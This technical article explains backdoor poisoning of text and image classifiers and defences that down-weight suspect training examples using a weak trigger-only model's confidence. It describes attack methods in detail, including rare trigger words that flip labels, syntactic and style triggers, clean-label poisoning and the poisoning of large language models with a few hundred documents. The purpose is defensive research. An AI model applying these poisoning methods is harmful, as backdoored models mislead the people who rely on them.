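# Down-weighting suspected poisoned training examples by the confidence of a trigger-only model

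## Background: poisoned examples as shortcuts and as wrong labels

In a backdoor attack on a machine-learning model, the attacker adds a feature, the trigger, to some of the training examples and gives those examples a label of the attacker's choice, the target label. A model trained on this data behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the target label whenever the trigger is present. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, identifies BadNets as the first such attack. In this 2017 method, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. Attacks on text classifiers followed.

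One defence is to train a second, deliberately weak model on the same suspect data and use its predictions to weight each training example. The reasons for this are easier to see once we know that a single poisoned example does two separate kinds of damage.

### One poisoned review

Suppose a classifier is trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative. An attacker inserts the meaningless token "cf" into many of the negative reviews in the training set and switches their labels to positive.

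The token "cf" comes from Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, who used it along with "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb". All five are rare, because a common word would set off the backdoor on unrelated texts and somebody would notice. In one test sentence about a "lifeless movie", putting "cf" before "lifeless" raised the backdoored model's probability for "positive" from 0.10% to 100%. Kurita and colleagues tampered with a pre-trained model's weights rather than with training data, but later work on data poisoning adopted their tokens.

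The poison rate is the fraction of training examples that have been altered. *Setting the Trap* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) gives 1–10% as typical. Experiments on text sometimes use higher rates, such as 20%, which is about 13,500 poisoned sentences in a sentiment dataset of 67,349. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) reports that four of six attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, worked almost every time even at a poison rate of 0.5%.

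For large language models, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters with the same 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a study from Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic in which backdoors survived later training on clean data. Those models generate text, whereas the defence discussed here was developed around classifiers with a fixed set of labels. Still, a defender cannot assume that poisoned examples will make up a noticeable fraction of the data.

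### How researchers measure success

Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs with a trigger that the model assigns to the target label. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) counts only inputs whose true label is not the target label, because if the target label is positive, for example, a positive review classified as positive is no evidence of a backdoor.

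In *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model, on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, with rare-word triggers in 5% of the examples. The attack success rate (ASR) was 97.81%. Clean accuracy was 90.94%, against 91.16% for a model trained without poison, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

Even the unpoisoned model had an ASR above zero, because it put 11.18% of the reviews with trigger words in the target class, and 25.22% of the reviews that the attack had paraphrased into a fixed sentence structure. Some of this is ordinary error, and paraphrasing probably also blurs the meaning of some reviews. On AG News, a set of news items in four topics, the corresponding figures were 0.70% and 5.23%. An ASR of 10% is therefore about as good as a defence can be expected to achieve on the reviews,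 but a clear failure on AG News.

Two more quantities matter during training. Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to the label an example carries, whether or not that label is right. For the "cf" review it is the probability of "positive". Cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log(confidence)

A confidence of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a confidence of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a confidence of 0.01 gives 4.6. High confidence is therefore equivalent to low loss, and papers use the two terms interchangeably. Li and colleagues write the total training loss as the sum of a clean task over the untouched examples and a backdoor task over the poisoned ones. Ordinary training lowers both parts, and the defender's problem is that they cannot compute the two separately.

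### What can serve as a trigger

"cf" is a word trigger, the simplest kind in text. A sentence trigger is a fixed, irrelevant sentence that the attacker inserts into each poisoned text. Syntactic triggers are harder to see because the attacker paraphrases the text into one chosen structure, typically a subordinate clause, a comma and then the main clause, so no particular word reveals the poisoning. Stylistic triggers work in a similar way. For example, Tang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite texts in the style of the Bible. Attackers can use more than one kind, and Liu and colleagues also tested a mixture of word, sentence and syntactic triggers in the same training set.

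*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts image triggers into visible patches, faint patterns blended into the picture, natural attributes such as glasses, and transformations such as slight warping. Some attacks generate a different trigger for every image.

### Attacks that leave the labels alone

The "cf" attack changes labels, which makes it a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples keep labels that look correct. An attacker who can't control the labels may be limited to clean-label attacks. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus software assigns the labels.

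Poisoning a model is harder when the attacker leaves the labels alone. Turner and colleagues first tried adding the trigger only to images that already belonged to the target class. This mostly failed, and even at 25% poisoning the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class. The model could recognise those images from their content without relying on the trigger. The attack worked after they distorted the images slightly, which made the content harder to learn from but left the labels believable to a person.

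In the film-review example, a clean-label poisoned example would be a positive review that contains "cf" and keeps its positive label. A defence has no wrong label to remove, which is one reason clean-label attacks are harder for the weak-model method, which was designed for attacks that change labels.

### What the defender has to work with

The defender trains the model and can change any part of the training process. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that the defender has no prior knowledge of the backdoor, has no samples beyond the training set, and doesn't know whether that set is poisoned. Li and colleagues set up the problem in much the same way five years earlier, with companies, research institutes and government agencies in mind. Liu and colleagues add that without trusted examples, the defender has nothing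 to tune the defence on.

The training data may be clean, a possibility that tends to get too little attention. A defence that always discards the most suspicious tenth of the examples will discard a tenth of a clean dataset.

A small experiment by Turner and colleagues shows how trusted data can help find poisoned images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss on each image in a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. Poisoned images tended to get a high loss because their labels did not match their content. About 20 of the roughly 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

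Without clean data, this test gives the opposite result. Any model the defender trains also learns from the poison, and a model that has learned "cf means positive" assigns the poisoned review a very low loss. If the review stands out at all, it is because its loss is suspiciously low. The weak-model defence looks for poison among these low-loss examples.

### Two harms in one example

The first harm of the "cf" review is that it teaches the model a shortcut from the trigger to the target label. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) treats this shortcut as a deliberately planted version of an older problem, spurious correlation. For example, models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another have learned to answer "contradiction" whenever they see words like "nobody" or "never", because the training data happened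 to pair those words with that label.

It is also much stronger than the accidental kind. He and colleagues measure the link between a word and a label with a z-score:

z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the label's overall share of the data, p̂ is its share among the examples that contain the word, and n is the number of those examples. Suppose half of all reviews are positive. An ordinary word that occurs in 1,000 reviews, 55% of them positive, scores about 3. If "cf" occurs in 1,000 reviews and all of them are labeled "positive", it scores about 32. He and colleagues discarded examples that contained extreme outliers, and this caught every example with rare-word triggers in all four of their datasets. The same method missed about a quarter of the poisoned examples on AG News with syntactic triggers, which is a good reason to want a detector that works without knowing the trigger's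 form.

The second harm is ordinary label noise, the kind a careless annotator would introduce. Apart from "cf", the review describes a lifeless film, but its label is "positive". To the extent that a model learns from the rest of the text, it learns something false about what "lifeless" means.

Liu and colleagues point out that backdoors differ in this respect from the accidental shortcuts that earlier methods were designed for. When a sentence containing "nobody" is labeled "contradiction", the label is usually correct, so a model that is stopped from relying on "nobody" can still learn something better from the example. If the same method stops the model from relying on the trigger "cf", the model still has a hostile review with a positive label to learn from.

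Blocking the shortcut could therefore make the wrong labels more harmful. An undefended model can use the trigger to fit the wrong label, which leaves what it has learned about "lifeless" more or less intact. If the model cannot use the trigger, it has to fit the label using the rest of the text. Liu and colleagues' results on AG News are consistent with this. They started from product of experts (PoE), which trains a weak model and a full model together through the normalised product of their predicted probabilities, so that the full model learns what the weak one has not. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

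| Training on AG News | Word trigger (5% poison) | Sentence trigger (5%) | Syntactic trigger (20%) | Mixed triggers (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison, no defence | 94.49 | 94.49 | 94.49 | 94.49 |
| Poison, no defence | 94.47 | 94.42 | 94.50 | 94.13 |
| Poison, PoE alone | 89.76 | 91.83 | 90.29 | 89.79 |

Poisoning alone barely reduced accuracy, but poisoning combined with PoE reduced it by 2.7 to 4.7 points. PoE alone did not reduce accuracy much, since it reached 94.32% on unpoisoned AG News.

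Wrong labels may not explain the whole loss. If they did, the loss should grow with the poison rate, but word triggers at 5% did as much damage as mixed triggers at 20%. On SST-2 the effect nearly disappears. PoE ended 0.4 to 1.7 points below the unpoisoned model, and training with no defence lost about as much at the higher poison rate. Poisoned examples have wrong labels by construction, but how much those labels hurt seems to depend heavily on the dataset.

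A defence that only blocks the shortcut therefore leaves part of the problem in place, so Liu and colleagues added a denoising step to deal with the rest. One option is to repair the labels. *NCL* (2023) describes a defence that rewrites each text several times to break up any trigger, takes a vote on the new labels, and treats a label that changes as probably the attacker's work. The option covered here takes less computation. It keeps the suspect label but multiplies the example's loss by a number between 0 and 1, called the noise weight, so that the example has less influence on training.

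### The argument for trusting a weak model's confidence

Liu and colleagues call their full method Denoised Product of Experts (DPoE), and one version of it takes the noise weight from the weak model, which they call the trigger-only model. The reasoning is that a trigger is simpler than the task, so a model learns it first, and a model with too little capacity for the task learns little else. That model will then be confident about the labels of poisoned examples and unsure about most clean ones, so its confidence can be used to identify poison. Giving the identified examples a low weight should keep most of the wrong labels out of the main model's training while losing few useful clean examples. Each step depends on the one before, but some are better supported than others. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) notes that many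 defences that act during training already rely on poisoned data behaving differently early on, for instance through a faster fall in loss. The claim that little clean data is lost has less support, because a review that simply calls a film wonderful is also easy, and a weak model may be just as confident about its label.

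## The trigger-only model and the premise that triggers are learned first

The trigger-only model's training data does not mark which examples are poisoned, and no example consists of a trigger alone. "Trigger-only" therefore describes what the defender hopes the model will learn. The defender limits the model's capacity (the range of patterns it can fit) to make it likely that the model learns only the triggers.

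Papers on this defence often conflate two claims. The first is that a model of any size learns the trigger early in training, before it learns the task. The second is that a weak model can learn the trigger but not the task. There is good evidence for the second claim, at least for simple triggers. The first holds for many image networks but fails for pretrained language models, which is a problem for this defence because researchers developed it on language models.

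### How to build a weak model

A modern text classifier is a stack of transformer layers, twelve in BERT's base version, each of which updates the representation of every word using the words around it. In DPoE, Liu and colleagues use only the first several layers as the trigger-only model. A coefficient, β, sets how strongly this model's prediction counts in the joint prediction on which both models train. A larger β is meant to make the trigger-only model learn more of the trigger. On a set of tweets labelled offensive or harmless, varying β changed the defence's results only slightly.

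Tang and colleagues' honeypot is smaller. It is a single transformer layer with a classification layer on top, and its input is the output of layer 1 of a pretrained model such as RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT.

One small model may not be enough if an attacker plants a rare word in some texts and rewrites others in a different style. Graf, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, replaced the single trigger-only model with several and called the result Nested Product of Experts. A small extra network, the gate, decides for each input how much each weak model counts:

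q = g₁ log b₁ + g₂ log b₂ + … + g_k log b_k

Here b₁ to b_k are the k weak models' predicted probabilities, and g₁ to g_k are the gate's weights, which add up to 1. Suppose there are two classes, and the gate gives a weight of 0.8 to a model that puts 90% on "positive" and 0.2 to a model that puts 50% on it. The mixture then puts about 85% on "positive" once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The mixture replaces the single weak model during training, and the defender discards it afterwards. Graf and colleagues settled on four weak models, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

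Nested Product of Experts is also an exception to the usual practice of training the weak model without labelled examples of triggers. Graf and colleagues assume that the defender has a small set of clean examples. The defender adds made-up triggers to some of them, using a different type for each weak model, and trains each model to tell altered texts from unaltered ones. The attacker's trigger remains unknown, so this helps only if, for example, learning to spot one odd sentence structure helps a model spot another.

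This preparation sometimes helps. On TREC, a set of just under 6,000 questions in six categories, a syntactic trigger had an attack success rate of 4.2% with preparation and 99.8% without it. On SST-2, the film-review sentences, preparation made things worse, with a rate of 40.0% compared with 12.9% without it. For word triggers, the unprepared weak models kept the rate below 9% on all three datasets. Graf and colleagues also reran DPoE on SST-2 with a syntactic trigger and got 90.6%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 23.0% with the same type of denoising. An unprepared weak model seems to learn rare-word triggers reliably, but whether it learns a syntactic trigger depends on the dataset and probably on the settings.

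Image networks that start from random weights have no pretrained lower layers to reuse, so Zhu and colleagues add a shallow branch that runs from the input to the final classifier, parallel to the main network. The branch has one convolution block for each time the main network halves the image's resolution. WRN-16-1, a small sixteen-layer network, gets two blocks, and the larger ResNet-18 gets three. Each block also computes an attention map that amplifies some regions of the image, which should help the branch pick out a patch that looks the same every time. For transformers that classify images, the branch is a transformer with half as many blocks as the main network. The defender deletes the branch after training.

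### A loss that favours a head start

Besides limiting capacity, Tang and colleagues changed the honeypot's loss. Let f be the honeypot's confidence in the label an example carries. Generalised cross-entropy is

L = (1 − f^q) / q, where q is greater than 0 and at most 1.

When q is close to 0, f^q is close to 1 + q log f, so L approaches −log f, which is ordinary cross-entropy. When q is 1, L is 1 − f.

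To see what this changes, compare the gradients, which determine how far each example moves the model's parameters θ. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂θ = −f^(q−1) · ∂f/∂θ

The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy is −(1/f) · ∂f/∂θ. Dividing one by the other leaves f^q, so

∂L/∂θ = f^q · ∂(−log f)/∂θ

The new loss therefore multiplies each example's usual gradient by f^q. Tang and colleagues chose q = 0.5, so the multiplier is the square root of the confidence.

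They describe this as giving more weight to examples that the honeypot already predicts confidently. That is true relative to ordinary cross-entropy, but an example's influence on the model also shrinks as the model fits it. The table shows both effects by giving the size of the gradient with respect to the label's logit, the score the model computes for that label before converting scores into probabilities.

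| Confidence f | Multiplier √f | Ordinary gradient, 1 − f | New gradient, √f · (1 − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Under ordinary cross-entropy, an example at confidence 0.01 influences training about twice as strongly as one at 0.5. Under the new loss, its influence is less than a third of the other's. Influence is greatest at f = q/(1 + q), which is one third when q is 0.5. The honeypot therefore learns little from examples it gets badly wrong and mostly from those it already partly fits.

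Tang and colleagues borrowed this loss from research on noisy labels, where it serves nearly the opposite purpose. Carelessly mislabelled examples are usually hard to fit, so giving hard examples less weight protects the model from them. In a backdoor attack, the mislabelled examples are supposed to be easy to fit, so the same loss makes the honeypot focus on them.

However, the formula does not refer to triggers. The loss strengthens whatever the honeypot fits first, which could instead be reviews that contain "wonderful". The loss therefore relies on the premise that triggers are learned first and provides no evidence for it. With a word trigger on SST-2, the honeypot did learn the trigger first. As Tang and colleagues raised q from 0.1 to 0.7, the honeypot fitted the poisoned examples faster and its loss on clean examples rose. Very large values of q made training unstable.

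### What the lower layers contain

The best evidence that a weak model can learn a trigger without learning the task comes from a probing experiment by Tang and colleagues. They poisoned 5% of SST-2, once with the rare word "bb" and once by rewriting texts in the style of the Bible. They froze a pretrained RoBERTa and trained a separate small classifier, or probe, on the output of each layer. The probe has the same design as the honeypot, so the experiment measures fairly directly what a honeypot could learn from each layer.

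For both triggers, probes on layers 0 to 4 reached a very low loss on poisoned validation examples and a much higher loss on clean ones. Probes on layers 1 and 4 took about 300 training steps to learn the word trigger. At 32 examples a step, that is 9,600 examples, of which about 480 would be poisoned. In a two-dimensional plot of the layer-1 probe's internal representations, poisoned and clean reviews also form separate groups, while positive and negative reviews are mixed together.

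Earlier studies of BERT suggest why. Its lower layers mostly carry information about words and phrases, syntax is strongest in the lower and middle layers, and meaning becomes prominent only in higher layers. A rare word can therefore be detected in the lowest layers. More surprisingly, biblical style apparently can be too, perhaps because it includes distinctive words such as "thee" and "unto".

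Tang and colleagues then moved the honeypot to higher layers, using word triggers on SST-2 and on IMDB, a set of longer film reviews. The main model's attack success rate stayed below 10% with the honeypot at layers 0 to 3, but rose from layer 4 to layer 6. The trigger was still present in those higher layers, since poisoned examples stood apart from clean ones at every layer. But clean examples had probably become easier for the honeypot, so its confidence no longer distinguished the two. Although the honeypot was the same size at every layer, it stopped working when its input already contained much of the answer to the real task.

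The result also holds for a pretrained image network, at least for very simple triggers. Tang and colleagues repeated the probing on a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with a small white square or a black line as the trigger. The lower layers again held enough information to recognise the trigger but too little to classify the images well.

These experiments test what a weak model can learn more than when a full model would learn it. In the honeypot defence, the weak model learns the trigger first partly because Tang and colleagues train it alone before the main model starts training. With a word trigger on SST-2, the attack still succeeded every time after a head start of 200 steps, but a head start of 400 steps cut its success rate to 8.6%. On IMDB, 200 steps were enough.

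### Where the trigger really does come first

The claim that triggers are learned first comes mainly from Anti-Backdoor Learning, an image defence by Li and colleagues. They found that the loss on poisoned examples falls much faster than the loss on clean ones, and they used this to isolate poison early in training. When an example's loss drops below a set threshold, training pushes it back up. The loss on clean examples tends to hover around the threshold, while the loss on poisoned examples falls too fast to be held there. The defender then sets aside the examples with the lowest loss and later trains the model to unlearn them.

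Li and colleagues isolate only a small share of the data, such as 1% when the poison rate is 10%. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that means picking 500 when 5,000 are poisoned. A method can pick those 500 very accurately without identifying the other 4,500. Isolating a few examples is much easier than giving every training example a sensible noise weight, so success at isolation is weaker support for the weighting rule than it looks.

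Even for images, the speed difference depends on the attack. Zhu and colleagues ran Anti-Backdoor Learning against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The final attack success rate was 0.7% for BadNets, which uses a fixed patch, but 94.2% for an attack that generates a different trigger for each image. Some of the failures may come from the unlearning stage, but a trigger that varies between images also has less of the repetition that makes a patch quick to learn.

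Pretrained language models learn clean examples before poisoned ones. Tang and colleagues adapted Anti-Backdoor Learning to text and checked what share of the isolated 1% was poisoned. They tried three loss thresholds and three lengths for the isolation stage.

| Length of isolation stage | Loss threshold 0.5 | Loss threshold 1.0 | Loss threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 2.1% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
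| Five epochs | 11.7% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Ten epochs | 13.5% | 15.3% | 15.6% |

If the poison rate was 5%, as in most of their experiments, picking examples at random would have scored about 5%. After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the method therefore did no better than chance. At the lowest threshold it did worse, because the examples with the lowest loss were mostly clean. The defence built on this isolation left attack success rates between 67% and 91%.

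Tang and colleagues explain that the full model learns the task before the trigger because the top layers of a pretrained language model already hold rich information about meaning. Sorting reviews by sentiment therefore takes only a small adjustment, while the link between the trigger "bb" and a label is entirely new to the model.

This weakens part of the original case for DPoE. Liu and colleagues justified their shallow model partly by the finding that backdoors are easier to learn than clean data, for which they cited Anti-Backdoor Learning and one other paper. But their own experiments used pretrained BERT and Llama 2, where backdoors do not seem to be learned faster. The shallow model can still work because it uses only the bottom layers, which lack the higher-level knowledge that makes the task easy for the full model. The trigger is then the easiest thing left for it to learn.

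### Fine-tuning and training from scratch

This also explains why the defence has an easier problem when fine-tuning a pretrained model than when training from scratch. Zhu and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 poisoned with the BadNets patch, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other started from random weights. The poisoned images formed a fairly isolated cluster in the pretrained network's internal representations but were mixed in with clean images in the other network's. This is a single plot for a single attack, and such plots can mislead, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

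It also means that a network that learns the trigger faster may separate poisoned examples from clean ones less well. A network trained from scratch may learn a patch very quickly while its representations of poisoned and clean images overlap, whereas a pretrained network may learn the trigger slowly yet keep the two well apart. A defence that relies on early loss should therefore suit training from scratch, and a honeypot on the lower layers should suit fine-tuning.

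Zhu and colleagues designed their parallel branch for training from scratch, and they compared what the two branches learned. They attached a two-block branch to WRN-16-1, averaged the two outputs with equal weight, and trained on CIFAR-10 for five epochs under each of five attacks. Early in training, the shallow branch had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the main branch. After one epoch, images with the BadNets patch formed a tight cluster in the shallow branch's internal representations, but in the main branch's they were spread out and often lay near images of their true class.

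They also compared the gradients at the two branches' outputs to check that neither had an advantage at the start. Before training, the gradients were about equal in size and pointed in almost exactly the same direction, for both clean and poisoned images. Within six epochs, the gradient on poisoned images was over 20 times larger in the shallow branch than in the other under BadNets, and over 1,000 times larger under two clean-label attacks. On clean images, the ratio stayed near 1.

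Some of this gap follows from averaging the outputs. When two branches share a loss this way, the gradient each receives contains a factor equal to its own confidence in the label. Generalised cross-entropy with q = 1 has the same multiplier, but here it determines which branch learns an example. A small lead on the poisoned images therefore reinforces itself. Averaging cannot explain why the shallow branch takes the lead on poisoned images in particular. Zhu and colleagues attribute that to the branch's simplicity, its attention maps and the sameness of the trigger, whose gradients add up across examples while those of varied clean images partly cancel.

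Even if one part of the network learns a trigger first, another part can still learn it later. Zhu and colleagues warn that without further measures the main branch will eventually memorise the backdoor too. When they trained both branches to the end without the extra losses that keep them apart, attack success rates averaged 90.8% over five attacks. The defence therefore has to act on the early difference while it exists.

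Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, found something similar inside a single network. ResNet-18 has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, giving a short path through the network. Weakening these connections in an already backdoored network often reduced the attack success rate faster than the clean accuracy. But suppressing the connections' gradients during training left the attack almost as effective as before. A trigger may act mainly through a short path when there is one, but attacks also succeed on networks without skip connections.

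### How weak is weak enough

The trigger-only model misses complicated triggers if it is too weak, but if it is too strong, it also learns the task, and its high confidence on an example becomes poor evidence that the example is poisoned. Zhu and colleagues tested this by varying the size of the parallel branch on WRN-16-1. The table gives the main network's attack success rate in percent.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | One block | Two blocks, no attention map | Two blocks | Three blocks |
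|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blend (faint pattern) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 81.71 | 81.41 | 1.33 | 80.41 |
| Dynamic (different for each image) | 86.34 | 88.08 | 1.06 | 65.16 |

For simple triggers, a branch of any size works. For the two complicated ones, the defence fails if the branch has one block more or fewer than the standard two. The three-block branch does learn the trigger, but its confident predictions disrupt the scheme that divides examples between the branches, and the main network learns the poison. The other settings stayed at values chosen with the two-block branch, which may make two blocks look better than they would if each size were tuned separately. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune for it either. The rule of one block for each halving of resolution gives a starting point.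 Zhu and colleagues suggest adjusting the branch when new attacks appear, which requires someone to have noticed them.

Size matters much less in fine-tuning. On a pretrained image transformer with twelve blocks, the attack succeeded 2.69% of the time with a one-block branch, and less than 0.1% of the time with branches of three, six and nine blocks. Clean accuracy was only 0.07 points lower with the largest branch than with the smallest. The attack was BadNets, which uses a simple trigger, so these results are weak evidence about complicated triggers.

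In experiments on text from SST-2 with several kinds of trigger mixed together, Graf and colleagues saw attack success fall slightly as they added layers to their weak models. They suspect that the best depth depends on the trigger, with fewer layers for rare-word triggers than for syntactic ones, but they gave all their weak models the same depth.

The weak model also learns some of the real task, however small it is. Zhu and colleagues found that their branch learned easy clean images in the first epochs. Its clean accuracy dropped to about 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes, only after their extra losses had separated the branches. At a poison rate of 1%, the BadNets and Blend triggers were harder to distinguish from easily learned clean features, and the branch prevented the main network from learning some of those features.

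If the dataset contains no poison, the trigger-only model can learn only easy clean features. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it then picks up superficial features of the task, but argue that this is welcome because a robust main model shouldn't rely on them anyway. That is plausible for a word like "nobody" in the contradiction task, where the word only happens to go with a label. It is less plausible for "wonderful" in a film review. That word is superficial in the sense that a shallow model can use it, but it is also a good reason to call the review positive.

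## The weighting rule, step by step

Since a word like "wonderful" can make the trigger-only model confident about a clean review, a defender has to decide how much confidence is suspicious and how much weight a suspicious example should lose. In the first version of their paper, from May 2023, Liu and colleagues settle both with one rule:

w = 1 − b if b > γ, and w = 1 otherwise

Here w is the noise weight, b is the trigger-only model's confidence in the example's label, and γ is a threshold the defender sets. The later version of the paper describes the rule only in words, as giving less weight to examples that the trigger-only model predicts with high confidence. Of the four denoising steps that Liu and colleagues tried, this rule is the only one that uses the trigger-only model to decide which labels to distrust. The other three (R-Drop, label smoothing and symmetric cross-entropy) are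 general remedies for noisy labels that apply the same formula to every example.

The weight drops sharply at the threshold. With γ = 0.9, an example at b = 0.90 keeps its full weight, while one at b = 0.91 keeps only 0.09 of it. The weight then falls smoothly, to 0.05 at b = 0.95 and 0.01 at b = 0.99. The size of the drop equals γ, so a lower threshold makes the drop smaller but down-weights more examples. Because b changes throughout training, an example near the threshold can go from full weight to less than a tenth and back within a few steps, even though its b has barely changed.

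### Ancestry in research on accidental shortcuts

The rule comes from research on spurious correlations, where the weak model is called a "bias-only model". Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built such models for shortcuts they already knew about. For questions about images, their bias-only model received only the question type, which was enough to guess "tennis" for a question starting with "What sport". As a baseline, they trained the main model with every example weighted by 1 − b and no threshold.

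One of their experiments shows how this weight can fail. They took sentence pairs with three possible labels and added a token to each that matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled out one label and left two. The bias-only model could learn this pattern perfectly and still assign only about 50% probability to the correct label. Nearly every example therefore got about the same weight, which is probably why reweighting performed poorly. Reweighting needs the bias-only model to be confident on the shortcut examples, not just to have learned the shortcut.

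Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, had the same problem when they dropped the assumption that the defender knows the shortcut. Their weak model is a copy of the main model trained on a small random subset of the data. After one pass over 5,000 examples, most of its predictions had a confidence of about 0.4, barely above the 0.33 of a random guess among three labels. Three passes over 2,000 examples made it much more confident. They then used it to compute the weights, again 1 − b, for the rest of the training data.

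DPoE's trigger-only model, by contrast, trains on the same examples that it scores. A high b could therefore mean that the model has memorised the example, whether or not it contains a trigger. Clark and colleagues mention this risk for their weak models but consider it small, because such models are usually too simple to memorise much.

The threshold appears in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021), which added it so that only examples in the high-confidence range would lose weight. The paper's rule for the main model is the same as DPoE's, with γ = 0.8, and its weak model is a small classifier that takes the output of BERT's third layer as input. Ghaddar and colleagues trained on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, and tested on HANS, a set designed to catch models that rely on shared words. Most of the improvement on HANS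 came from weighting the main model's training examples. Accuracy was 71.2% with the full method, 62.8% without that weighting, and 62.4% for ordinary BERT.

In DPoE, the product of experts already blocks the shortcut, and the weight is there to deal with wrong labels. So the ideal weight differs from the one in earlier research, where the down-weighted examples had correct labels and were still useful. To avoid losing the information in those examples, Utama and colleagues gradually increased their weight by raising the weak model's probabilities to a power α that shrinks during training, then rescaling them. With two classes and b = 0.99, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduces b to 0.91 and raises the weight from 0.01 to 0.09. This makes sense for a correctly labeled review, but for a poisoned one it would bring back a wrong label towards the end of training.

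### The product of experts

DPoE trains both models on a joint prediction:

p̂ = softmax(log p + β log b)

In this formula, p and b stand for the two models' full lists of probabilities, one for each class. Written out for class k, the joint probability is p_k · b_k^β, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. The loss for a batch of N examples is then

L = −(1/N) Σ w log p̂

where p̂ is now the joint probability of the label an example carries. From here on, p, b and p̂ without a subscript all refer to that label.

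The effect on the main model is easiest to see from the gradient with respect to its logits. Taking the logarithm of p only subtracts the same constant from every logit, and the softmax ignores such constants. The joint prediction is therefore an ordinary softmax over the main model's logits with β log b added to them. For the logit z of the given label, this gives

∂L/∂z = −w (1 − p̂)

for a single example. Without a defence, the factor would be 1 − p. The product replaces the main model's own error with the error of the two models together. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, used the same gradient to explain why the method works, and Liu and colleagues took over their argument. When the weak model spreads its probability evenly over the classes, p̂ equals p and the main model trains as usual. When the weak model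 is nearly certain of the label, p̂ is usually close to 1 and there is little left for the main model to learn.

The same calculation for the trigger-only model's logit gives −βw (1 − p̂). At β = 1, each example therefore pushes both models equally hard, and exchanging the two models leaves the formula unchanged. The formula doesn't determine that the small model learns the trigger and the large one the task. That division has to come from the small model's limited capacity and the low layers it uses.

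In earlier methods, Clark and colleagues trained the weak model first and then froze it, as did Utama and colleagues. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained both models together but gave the weak one its own loss. DPoE's trigger-only model has only the joint loss, so it learns little from any example that the main model has already fitted. This may help with pretrained language models. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that such models learn only the original task at first and learn the backdoor later. If the main model does the same here, p̂ on the clean reviews is soon close to 1 and the trigger-only model learns little from them.

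Clark and colleagues also tried a version in which the main model sets the exponent β separately for each input. The model sometimes set β to zero and learned the shortcut itself, so they had to add a penalty to discourage this. With a fixed β, the model cannot set the exponent to zero.

They also state that multiplying the two predictions is exactly right, apart from a correction for how common each class is, if the shortcut is statistically independent of everything else in the input among examples with the same label. An attack that changes labels violates this condition. Among reviews labelled "positive", the ones containing "cf" are hostile and the ones without it are favourable, so the presence of "cf" is strongly correlated with the rest of the text. For backdoors, the product is therefore a useful approximation without a strict probabilistic justification.

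### One training step

For the hostile review that contains "cf" and is labeled "positive", this example uses β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Early in training, the main model might assign similar probabilities to the labels while the trigger-only model has already learned the trigger.

1. Each model reads the review. The main model puts 50% on "positive" and the trigger-only model puts 99% on it.
2. The training program multiplies the probabilities for each class, which gives 0.495 for "positive" and 0.005 for "negative". Rescaled to add up to 1, the joint probability of "positive" is 0.99.
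3. Since 0.99 is above the threshold, the weight is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01.
4. The review contributes 0.01 × −log 0.99, or about 0.0001, to the loss. The program adds this to the other examples' contributions and divides by N.
5. The gradient of this loss flows back into both models, and the program updates both.

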